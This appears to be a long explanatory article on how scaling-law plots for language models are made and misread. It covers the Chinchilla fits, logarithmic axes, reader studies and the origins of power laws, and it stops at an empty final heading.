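# Common misreadings of scaling-law plots and claims

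## What does a scaling-law plot show?

A scaling-law plot charts the performance of AI models against the resources used to make them. In the standard version, the horizontal axis is the amount of computation used to train language models, and the vertical axis is the error they make when predicting text. The points fall along a smooth descending curve. Researchers fit a short formula, called a scaling law, to the points and use it to predict the error of models larger than any in the experiment. Developers rely on these formulas to decide how big a model to build and how much text to train it on. Outsiders use the same plots to argue about where AI is heading.

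The modern form of the plot goes back to two papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that error falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed budget of computation between a bigger model and more text. They tested their answer by building a model named Chinchilla, and the whole approach is now known by that name.

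### The quantities on the axes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that token, in units called nats. The overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the text.

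Suppose the text is "cats chase mice" and each word is one token. The model gives "cats" a probability of 1 in 100, then "chase" 1 in 20, then "mice" 1 in 2. The surprises are 4.61, 3.00 and 0.69 nats, and the loss is their average, 2.76. A model that gave every one of these tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Picking each time among about 16 equally likely tokens would give a loss of 2.76, since e^2.76 is about 16.

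The loss is averaged over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides the text. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the same text split into longer tokens has a higher loss per token. Losses from models with different tokenizers therefore can't be compared directly.

Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP. For a model that passes once through its data, a good approximation is

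C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Making the plot

Researchers fix a recipe before they train any models. The recipe is everything that stays the same while scale varies: the model architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the training data mix, the tokenizer, how carefully the researchers tune the settings, and the rule for splitting compute between model size and data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) lists four stages: designing the recipe, training the models, evaluating them and fitting the formula. Choices at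 each stage can change the final curve.

Hoffmann and colleagues made their plot in several ways, and the easiest to follow starts from nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes. Because 6ND is fixed within a budget, larger models are trained on fewer tokens. Loss plotted against model size for one budget forms a U-shaped curve. Loss rises on the right because the large models were trained on too little text, and on the left because the small models cannot make good use of all their training text. The bottom of the curve is the best loss achievable with that budget. The plot of loss against compute uses only this lowest point from each budget.

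The curve on a scaling-law plot traces the lowest losses among many runs, and readers easily forget that the other runs were discarded. A typical run, with a careless split of compute between model size and data or poor training settings, lies above the curve.

Settings strongly affect scaling-law results, especially for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations, no law was visible, and with 16, the points were too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and an accurate law required 256. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned models, and someone who trains a few small models on default settings should not expect to see it.

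### The formula

The most widely used formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised, has five constants:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the level the formula approaches as both N and D grow without limit. Whether E is also the entropy of language is a separate question. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters. A sets the size of the penalty, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. Doubling N divides the penalty by 2^α. The term B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, and B and β play the same roles as A and α. The reducible loss is the sum of the two penalties.

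*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants using data rebuilt from a figure in the 2022 paper. In the figure's vector graphics, the position of each dot gave a run's model size and compute, and the dot's colour gave its loss. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the losses are accurate to about 0.01. The paper recovered 245 runs this way and dropped five that had unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter. The constants in the 2022 paper fit these points badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. Those constants also implied that the best split was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit gives around 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

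Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same recovered data and got

E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473, β = 0.3672

which is almost identical to what Besiroglu and colleagues had found. The earlier paper also gives standard errors: 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent, but 1,293 on a B of 2,085. That last one looks alarming. It mostly means that B and β can trade off against each other, a larger B with a steeper β giving nearly the same losses over the range of the data. The curve is much better pinned down than the constants are.

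### The reference curve

The formula still has two inputs, and the plot has only compute on its horizontal axis. To get from one to the other, fix C and ask which split gives the lowest loss. Since D = C/(6N), the loss depends on N alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio of β to α, which with these constants is nearly one to one. Combining this with ND = C/6 gives

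N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) ≈ 0.113

The powers of C come to 0.514 for N and 0.486 for D, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Put both back into the formula and each penalty shrinks as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.1785. Adding them up leaves a curve in compute alone:

L(C) = 1.817 + 2,730 × C^(−0.1785)

Call this the reference curve. Three points on it, each with a hundred times the compute of the one before:

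| Compute (FLOP) | Best N | Best D | Reducible loss | Loss | Position relative to the nine budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^19 | 0.66 billion | 15 billion | 0.805 | 2.62 | inside their range |
| 6 × 10^21 | 7.0 billion | 142 billion | 0.354 | 2.17 | twice the largest |
| 6 × 10^23 | 75 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.156 | 1.97 | 200 times the largest: extrapolation |

Every hundredfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by about 2.27. E does not move.

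The formula also gives the loss for a bad split between parameters and tokens. At the 6 × 10^19 budget, a model four times too big, with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 3.8 billion tokens, has a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.62. A model four times too small also has a loss of 2.72. The reference curve reaches that loss with about half the compute, so getting the model size wrong by a factor of four wastes about half the budget.

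*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found its guidance robust. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may deliberately choose a model that lies above the curve, training a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

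The numbers are quite reliable inside the range of the data. The last row of the table is less reliable because no run near that size went into the fit, although the row describes a model very close to Chinchilla in size and data. The original 2022 constants, in the unrounded form that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files, give 2.62 at 6 × 10^19 FLOP, the same as the refit. At 6 × 10^23 FLOP they give 1.92, while the refit gives 1.97. That gap of 0.05 is large compared with the whole reducible loss there, which is 0.156.

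Part of that gap comes from a known software problem, so it may be exaggerated. In a more general test, Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data, and searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread also comes from fitting software that stops short of the best fit, but in a synthetic example they found a 75-fold difference between two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible.

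Barkeshli and colleagues, who did the refit, also think the five-constant formula has no theoretical basis and should be replaced by more flexible methods. When they fitted a small neural network to the Chinchilla data instead, the error on held-out runs fell by almost half, and the compute exponent came out at 0.16 rather than 0.178. They concede that a neural network fit can't be interpreted. The five-constant formula is good enough for working through examples by hand, as long as the third decimal doesn't matter.

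### Why power laws look straight

Scaling plots usually have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP is as wide as the step from 10^20 to 10^21. On such axes a power law without a constant is a straight line. Start from L = K × C^(−γ) and take logarithms of both sides:

log L = log K − γ × log C

This is the equation of a line in log C with slope −γ, so the exponent γ is how steeply the line falls. With γ = 0.1785, each tenfold increase in compute divides L by 10^0.1785, or about 1.5, wherever on the line you start. If L also includes an added constant such as E, the line bends and this factor is no longer the same everywhere, unless the chart plots L − E.

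### Four kinds of plot

A training curve for one fixed recipe, such as the reference curve, shows the loss of models that differ only in scale. A cross-model scatter plot shows benchmark scores against training compute for models from different developers, each with its own recipe. A frontier trend shows the best result any model has achieved by each date. A plot of test-time compute shows how well a trained model does as it spends more computation on answering, for example through longer reasoning or more attempts. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of over 50 studies, gives this kind of scaling its own category.

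These plots can look nearly the same, with a logarithmic axis, a spread of points and a line through them, and people call all of them scaling laws. Most misreadings apply a conclusion from one kind of plot to another. The exponent of 0.1785, for instance, comes from models that share a recipe. It does not show how fast the best available model will improve per year, because that also depends on how quickly budgets grow and how often developers change the recipe.

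## How do logarithmic axes mislead readers about rates of change?

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on a linear axis. Each axis of a chart can be linear or logarithmic, and a straight line means something different in each of the four combinations.

| Chart | Logarithmic axis | What a straight line means | What the slope measures |
|---|---|---|---|
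| Linear | neither | adding 1 to x always adds the same amount to y | dy/dx |
| Log-y | vertical | adding 1 to x always multiplies y by the same factor | (1/y) × dy/dx |
| Log-x | horizontal | multiplying x by 10 always adds the same amount to y | x × dy/dx |
| Log-log | both | multiplying x by 10 always multiplies y by the same factor | (x/y) × dy/dx |

The rate of change, dy/dx, is how much y changes for each added unit of x. It equals the slope of the curve only when both axes are linear. A logarithmic x-axis multiplies that slope by x, a logarithmic y-axis divides it by y, and a log-log chart does both. A reader who judges the rate of change by eye from a chart with a logarithmic axis can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

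### One series on four charts

On the reference curve, the reducible loss is 0.805, 0.534, 0.354, 0.235 and 0.156 at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute, where one unit is 6 × 10^19 FLOP. We can plot these five points on charts 10 cm wide.

On the linear chart, the first four points sit in the leftmost centimetre. The curve drops steeply there and is almost flat across the rest of the chart. Most readers would conclude that scaling stopped working long ago.

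The log-y chart looks much the same. The four drops are now equally tall, but three of them still happen in the first centimetre.

On the log-x chart, the points are evenly spaced and the drops between them shrink from 0.271 to 0.180, 0.119 and 0.079, so the curve starts to level off. A reader would conclude that each step yields about a third less improvement than the one before, which is true if a "step" means a tenfold increase in compute.

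On the log-log chart, the points form a straight line and progress looks perfectly steady.

All four charts are correct, but the first and last steps look identical on the log-log chart. The first step used 9 extra units of compute to lower the loss by 0.271, while the last used 9,000 to lower it by 0.079. Per unit of compute, the loss fell about 3,400 times as much in the first step as in the last.

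### Log-y and log-x charts flatter different things

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People usually plot it with a logarithmic vertical axis, typically from 1,000 to 50 billion transistors over the years 1970 to 2020. This 50-million-fold increase, between 25 and 26 doublings, appears as a straight line. The doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 takes up as much height as the doubling from 25 billion to 50 billion. On a linear chart 10 cm tall, the point for a 2010 chip would be about 3 mm above the axis, and every point before 2000 would be closer to the axis than the thickness of the plotted line.

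The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), argues that a log-y chart understates progress because it makes exponential growth look linear. For a chart of transistor counts, that depends on what the transistors are used for. If each doubling is worth about the same to the user, the straight line represents the benefit fairly.

Ord objects mainly to log-x charts, which he thinks overstate progress. Suppose a model scores 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on a test with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of computation. On a log-x chart, these scores form a straight line that climbs steadily, but reaching 60% would take 10,000 hours.

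A log-x chart can also make steady growth look like a sudden take-off. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* gives the example Y = 25 + 0.3X, where Y is a model's accuracy and X is its number of parameters, so each added unit of X raises accuracy by 0.3. At X = 1, 10, 100 and 200, accuracy is 25.3, 28, 55 and 85. On a log-x chart, the line is nearly flat from 1 to 10, climbs from 10 to 100 and then rises much more steeply, as if the model had crossed a threshold.

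The article uses this illusion to argue against claims that large language models gain "emergent" abilities that nobody could predict from smaller models. The illusion is real, but as the article admits, the example doesn't show that actual models follow such a line. The test is to replot the data with a linear horizontal axis, which straightens out an illusory threshold but not a real one. Even diminishing returns can look like acceleration on a log-x chart. A score that grows with the square root of compute rises from 1 to 3.2, 10 and 32 over three tenfold increases in compute, so its curve bends upward.

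### Clipping, stretching and missing numbers

A logarithmic axis can't start at zero, because zero would be infinitely far down, so whoever draws the chart has to choose a lower limit. The natural choice is to clip both axes to the range of the data. Every falling power law then appears as the same straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right, and only the tick labels differ. Exponents of 0.05, 0.1785 and 0.5 look identical on such charts, although over a 10,000-fold range of compute they divide y by 1.6, 5.2 and 100 respectively.

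Clipping a logarithmic axis to a narrow range can also make its spacing nearly linear. Over the same range of compute, total loss on the reference curve falls from 2.62 to 1.97. The midpoint of a log axis clipped to those values is 2.27, compared with 2.30 on a linear axis.

The angle of the line also depends on the shape of the chart. If a tenfold step is equally long on both axes, the reducible loss on the reference curve falls at about 10 degrees. If the vertical steps are 5.6 times as long as the horizontal ones, the same line falls at 45 degrees. Comparing the steepness of two lines on one chart works if the question is about exponents, but comparing lines across two charts requires checking the scales first.

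Readers sometimes can't check how large a range a logarithmic axis covers. As Forethought points out, OpenAI's launch chart for its reasoning model o1 had no numbers on the compute axis. A straight line on such an axis could cover a tenfold increase in compute or a millionfold one.

Some charts label a logarithmic axis with exponents, such as 1, 2 and 3 where the values are 10, 100 and 1,000. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* warns that a reader who misses the word "log" in the title will get the scale completely wrong. Specialists can make the opposite mistake and read values as exponents. In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* (2018), the ecologist Duncan Menge recalls that a referee reviewing a paper on how scientists misread logarithmic axes read an axis running from 1 to 100 metres as running from 10^1 to 10^100.

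Logarithmic axes also make large uncertainties look small. On an axis that fits ten powers of ten into 10 cm, an error bar from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate is 9.5 mm long, so the estimate looks precise even though the ends of the bar differ by a factor of nine. The smallest disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found between extrapolated curves was a factor of 14 in compute, which would cover less than 12 mm on the same axis.

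Logarithmic axes also make scatter look smaller. In a letter to a statistics blog, Böck (2025) complained about a log-log scatter plot with a printed R² of 0.8. R² is the share of the variation in y that a fitted line accounts for, and Böck got 0.43 when recalculating it from the raw data. Böck called the printed value simply wrong, but suspected that someone had calculated it from the logarithms. If so, "wrong" seems too harsh. When R² is calculated from logarithms, a miss by a factor of two counts the same for small and large values, while the largest values dominate when it is calculated from raw data. Still, a high R² is easy to get on a log-log chart that covers a wide range. If the values are spread evenly over eight powers of ten and the typical miss is a factor of two, R² is 0.98.

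### How people read log scales

Several experiments have tested whether people make these mistakes, and trained scientists often do. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and randomly gave them graphs with linear or log-log axes. They received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On the overall measure, 93% read the graphs correctly with linear axes and 56% with log-log axes. The gap was much wider on some questions, such as one that 86% answered correctly with linear axes and 9% with log-log axes.

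In one question, people had to say which of two animal populations changed more steeply with distance. On linear axes, most saw that one population changed faster at short distances and the other at longer distances. On log-log axes, most thought that the population with the flatter line always changed more slowly. The actual rate of change is the slope on the log-log chart times y/x, so it also depends on the line's height. At x = 1, a line with exponent 0.1 and height 1.0 falls by 0.1 per unit, while a steeper line with exponent 0.2 and height 0.2 falls by only 0.04. Readers can make the same mistake when they compare the scaling curves of two recipes.

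Menge also reports that people's confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. Neither age nor career stage made a difference. The survey link went to about 8,000 addresses, and roughly one in eight responded. Respondents may not be typical, but that probably doesn't explain a gap between randomly assigned graphs.

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,074 US residents saw the country's COVID-19 death count plotted with either a linear or a log y-axis. When asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the log chart. For a similar question about an invented disease, the paper's regression implies 92% correct with the linear chart and 10% with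 the log chart. Guessing would get half right, so people were misreading the log chart in a consistent way, presumably by taking a flatter stretch of curve to mean fewer new deaths.

Both groups also guessed the death toll a week ahead. The average guess was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the log chart, and the actual figure was 54,256.

A reader of the blog post *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) objected that the questions favoured linear charts because they were all about changes over a single week. The log chart also had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000, where the answers lay. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule out better results with other questions or a better log chart.

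It is much less certain that misreading a chart changes anyone's opinions. Romano and colleagues report effects on worry and on support for policies such as closing businesses, but the unadjusted differences between their two groups are not significant at the 5% level. The effects reach that level only after adjusting for variables that include how well people understood the chart. The chart itself affected that understanding, so the adjusted results are a shaky basis for a causal claim. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, did find that log charts made people see COVID-19 as less dangerous and support interventions less. But Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, ran a similar experiment on 2,500 Canadians, one group of whom saw no chart, and found essentially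 no difference in support for confinement. They suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen plenty of both kinds of chart.

Log axes can help readers forecast growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) tested 122 volunteers, who saw the first 20 days of invented epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They badly underestimated it on linear charts, especially when the axis extended far above the data. On log charts, their guesses were closer for the slower-growing epidemics, and the range of the axis made no difference. However, the volunteers had first received a briefing on log scales, which most newspaper readers don't get.

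Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, offer the best explanation of why the studies disagree: the two scales suit different tasks. They gave 95 Lithuanian students an epidemic chart with one scale or the other:

| Task | Correct, linear | Correct, log |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value between two labelled marks | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
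| Say which of two countries a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, students had to read a value halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a log chart, and many chose 500 instead of the correct answer, 300. Computer science students did no better than language students at first. After two slides of explanation, the computer science students' accuracy on this question rose from 35% to 89%, while the language students' accuracy rose only from 50% to 58%.

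Log charts make prediction easier when growth is exponential, because the reader only has to extend a straight line. US deaths were already growing more slowly by the time Romano and colleagues ran their experiment, so extending the line at its earlier slope would overestimate later deaths. Readers also tend to extend the lines on scaling plots, whether or not the trend continues.

### The case for log axes

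The economist Irving Fisher wrote of the log scale in 1917 that "when one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." Romano and colleagues quote him to disagree, and the ecologists' results support them. But people plotting data that span many powers of ten have little choice but to use a log scale. The linear chart of the five points above was useless because four of them were squashed against the left edge. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) plot forty years of hard-drive capacity on both linear and log axes, and the early decades are legible only on the log chart.

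Log-y charts also make growth rates easy to compare. Two quantities that each double every year appear as parallel lines, even if one is a thousand times larger. Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* calls this the main use of a log scale, though only for readers trained to think in logarithms. A change in the growth rate shows up as a bend, which people are good at spotting. *Graphical Perception in a Pandemic* reports that participants in a 300-person experiment found it easier to pick out a curve among straight lines than a straight line among curves.

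Log axes are not the best way to show ratios, even though this should be their strength. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested several chart designs for values of very different sizes, with 26 or 27 people per design. People estimated ratios better from a design that shows the power of ten separately from the leading digits than from a log scale. The groups were small, but the result is a good reason to calculate ratios from the tick labels instead of judging them by eye.

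### Turning a log chart into a sentence

1. Read the tick labels on both axes. Equal differences between labels mean a linear axis, and equal factors mean a logarithmic one. If the labels are exponents, convert them to values. If an axis has no numbers, the chart gives a direction and no rate.
2. Pick two points on the line, far apart but within the data, and write down their x and y values. Halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a log axis is about 316.
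3. Write a sentence of the form "when x went from this to that, y went from this to that", using values and not distances on the page.
4. Work out what the next step costs. On a log-y chart against time, the doubling time is the time between the points × log 2 / log(ratio of the y values). On a log-x chart, the gain per tenfold increase is the difference in y divided by log10(ratio of the x values). On a log-log chart, the size of the exponent is log(ratio of the y values) / log(ratio of the x values), taking each ratio as larger over smaller, and halving a falling y takes 2^(1/exponent) times as much x.
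5. Read off both ends of any error bar as values, and add them to the sentence.

On the reference curve, raising compute by a factor of 10,000, from 6 × 10^19 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 5.2, from 0.805 to 0.156 nats per token, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.1785. The total loss falls from 2.62 to 1.97 nats per token. Halving the reducible loss once more would take about 49 times as much compute.

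## Is a straight line on log-log axes a law of nature?

People who call a straight scaling plot a law usually conflate three claims: that the points look straight on log-log axes, that a power law fits them better than other formulas do, and, most boldly, that the relation must also hold for models nobody has trained yet. The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

### Many curves look straight

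In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 random numbers from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (the distribution of a number whose logarithm follows a bell curve). For each sample, they plotted the share of numbers at or above x against x on log-log axes. All three plots looked roughly straight. Clauset and his coauthors conclude that a straight plot is necessary but not sufficient for a power law.

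Their statistical test did no better with so few numbers. It measures how far a sample is from the best-fitting power law and compares that distance with what chance alone would produce. With 100 numbers or fewer, the test could not rule out a power law for any of the three samples. It needed larger samples to rule one out for the two that did not come from a power law.

This test doesn't transfer directly to scaling plots, because Clauset and colleagues study how often values of different sizes occur, whereas a loss curve relates two measured quantities. Each point on a loss curve is also an average over a lot of text, so it is much less noisy than a single random draw. Still, a straight-looking plot has to be compared with other curves that might fit, and a few points may not be enough to separate them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 scaling papers,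 45 of which fit a power law. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind each fit used fewer than 50.

### A power law with a floor has to bend

For loss curves, there is a stranger problem. The standard formula doesn't produce a straight line in the first place, because it adds a constant to the power law. On log-log axes, the steepness of the reference curve at any point is

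local slope = 0.1785 × (L − E)/L

The fraction is the reducible share of the loss. It shrinks as compute grows, so the curve flattens.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible share | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^19 | 2.62 | 31% | 0.055 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2.17 | 16% | 0.029 |
| 6 × 10^23 | 1.97 | 8% | 0.014 |

The slope falls by a factor of four even though the same law holds throughout, and the reducible loss shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

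Over a short range, the bend is almost invisible. Between 6 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the reference curve is at most about 0.01 nats below a straight line joining its ends, which is about the precision of the losses recovered from the Chinchilla figure. But extending a straight line beyond the data can give badly wrong predictions. A line through the first two rows of the table has an exponent of 0.041 and reaches 1.80 at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is lower than E, so no amount of compute would reach that loss under the formula that generated the points.

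Leaving out the constant also worsens fits to real models. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with and without the constant. Omitting it nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times as large. They argue that a correct scaling plot of total loss should show a curve.

One remedy is to plot L − E, which should be straight, but this needs a very accurate E. An error in the third significant figure could lead someone to conclude wrongly that scaling is speeding up or slowing down. The standard error on E in the Chinchilla refit is 0.03. If we set E too high by that amount, the exponent on the reference curve appears to rise from 0.189 over the first hundredfold step to 0.205 over the next. If we set it too low by the same amount, the exponent appears to fall from 0.169 to 0.157.

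So a bend in total loss doesn't by itself mean that scaling has failed. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* gives a better test, which is whether models do worse than the known power law predicts. For the reference curve, scaling would fail this test if a well-tuned model at 6 × 10^23 FLOP had a loss clearly above 1.97, allowing for the uncertainty of the fit.

### Is the curved Chinchilla line worse than a power law?

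In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord notes that the Chinchilla paper's grey curve of loss against compute isn't quite straight on log-log axes. He concludes that the curve is not a power law, that the compute needed for better quality grows faster than any polynomial, and that this is "even worse scaling" than Kaplan and colleagues had found.

Ord has a point about total loss. He measures quality as 1/L, which can never exceed 1/1.817, or 0.55, on the reference curve, and the compute needed to approach that limit grows without bound. Under a pure power law, 1/L would have no upper limit.

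The conclusion that scaling got worse is much weaker. Kaplan's formula for loss against compute has an exponent of 0.050 and no constant term, so its line stays straight as loss falls toward zero, which would mean perfect prediction. If text is at all unpredictable, Kaplan's line has to bend too, and the straight version is wrong at large scales.

The two laws also hardly differ over the range where both had data. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* gives a formula for each, with some terms adjusted to make them comparable:

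Kaplan: L = 26.387/10^(0.05c)

Chinchilla: L = 1.69 + 514.5/10^(0.156c) + 560.2/10^(0.1512c)

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP. Putting in some values gives:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 10^30 | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The two losses differ by at most 0.05 in the first two rows and by 0.24 at 10^24. By 10^30, one is twice the other. Clauset and colleagues warn that formulas indistinguishable within the data can differ enormously outside it.

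Ord compares the slopes of total loss. The reference curve is steeper than Kaplan's line below about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and flatter above that. Comparing the exponents 0.050 and 0.1785 doesn't show which is steeper, because 0.050 describes the whole loss and 0.1785 only the reducible part. The grey curve does show that, as compute increases, scaling cannot remove a growing share of the remaining loss.

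### How well does a power law beat its rivals?

Barkeshli and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential, y = a + b × e^(−cx). Both formulas have three constants, including a floor, so neither is more flexible.

They fitted both formulas to many series of runs, each increasing either the model size or the amount of data while holding the other fixed. The table shows how many times larger the exponential's mean squared error was.

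| Training data | Loss against model size | Loss against data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a random graph | 7 | 24 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 56 | 390 |
| Web text, two-layer models | 11 | 53 |
| Web text, four-layer models | 9 | 6 |

The power law wins every time here. (The paper sums up the results for data as 50 to 100 times better in all cases, but the average errors in its own figure captions give the wider range above.)

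An exponential is easy to outperform, though. One with the same floor that passes through the first two rows of the reference-curve table would have almost no reducible loss left by 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A power law's better fit shows that loss keeps falling slowly, but it doesn't rule out other slow curves, such as a power law whose exponent drifts. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and the squared error was about a sixth of the five-constant formula's. Extra constants always help a fit, so this doesn't prove that the exponent really varies. They also found that the exponents depended on which range of data they fitted, and their confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

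A broken power law, which follows one exponent up to some point and another beyond it, is harder to rule out. On log-log axes, its reducible part looks like two straight lines joined by a bend. If every run so far lies on one side of the break, a simple power law will fit just as well, and no test on those runs can reveal the break.

### Where could the power law come from?

A good explanation of why the line is straight would help with extrapolation by showing what has to stay true for the line to continue. There are several candidate explanations, and they conflict.

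The most popular idea is that the data determine the scaling law. Language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose the k-th most useful pattern lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.5), and models learn the most useful patterns first. After a model has learned n patterns, the remaining reducible loss is roughly proportional to n^(−0.5), so learning four times as many patterns roughly halves it. On this view, the architecture hardly matters as long as it can learn the patterns, although it may still affect the constants.

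Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and calculate an exponent from measurements of the text. They need two quantities. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−p). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit as n^(−q). The argument then runs as follows:

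1. With D tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2).
2. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so it can use context up to a distance of about n = D^(1/(2p)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the reducible loss is about n^(−q), which is D^(−q/(2p)).

For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, p is 0.88 and q is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. With 100 times as much text, a model could use about 14 times as much context, and its reducible loss would fall by a factor of 2.3. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The team trained models on different amounts of text from each collection, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty over most of the range.

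That is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but the tests are small. The usable context was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. The predicted exponents are also far below the data exponent of 0.367 in the Chinchilla refit. The two results come from different text, and the rescaled losses that Cagnetta and colleagues plot seem to have no constant subtracted, which would lower the exponent. I don't expect their numbers to carry over to a frontier model.

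Cagnetta and colleagues' WikiText measurements show how a break in the line could arise. The correlations between tokens follow a broken power law, with one exponent up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues use the first exponent because their training sets were too small for longer distances to matter. If the theory is right, with enough data for those distances to matter, the value of p would change and the scaling curve would change slope, even if the training recipe stayed the same.

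But power laws in the data can't be the only cause of power-law scaling. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on random walks over a graph of about 8,000 nodes joined at random by about 50,000 edges. Each node is a token, each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the model predicts the next node. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor those of the steps follow a power law, and the next node depends only on the current one, so longer context can't help. The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, well above those for language.

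Simple counting shows how this can happen. Someone who estimates the probability of each step from D examples makes errors of about D^(−1/2). Near the best possible prediction, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so ordinary sampling noise produces a power law in which the extra loss shrinks as 1/D, with an exponent of 1. The trained models' data exponent was lower, so counting doesn't fully explain their curves.

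A power law can therefore have more than one cause, and a straight line isn't enough to tell which. Barkeshli and colleagues raise the possibility that better training would remove the power law in model size. Small models may often fail because the optimiser can't find good parameter values, even though they exist. With the best possible optimiser at every size, the curve might have a different shape.

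### The line appears only after careful tuning

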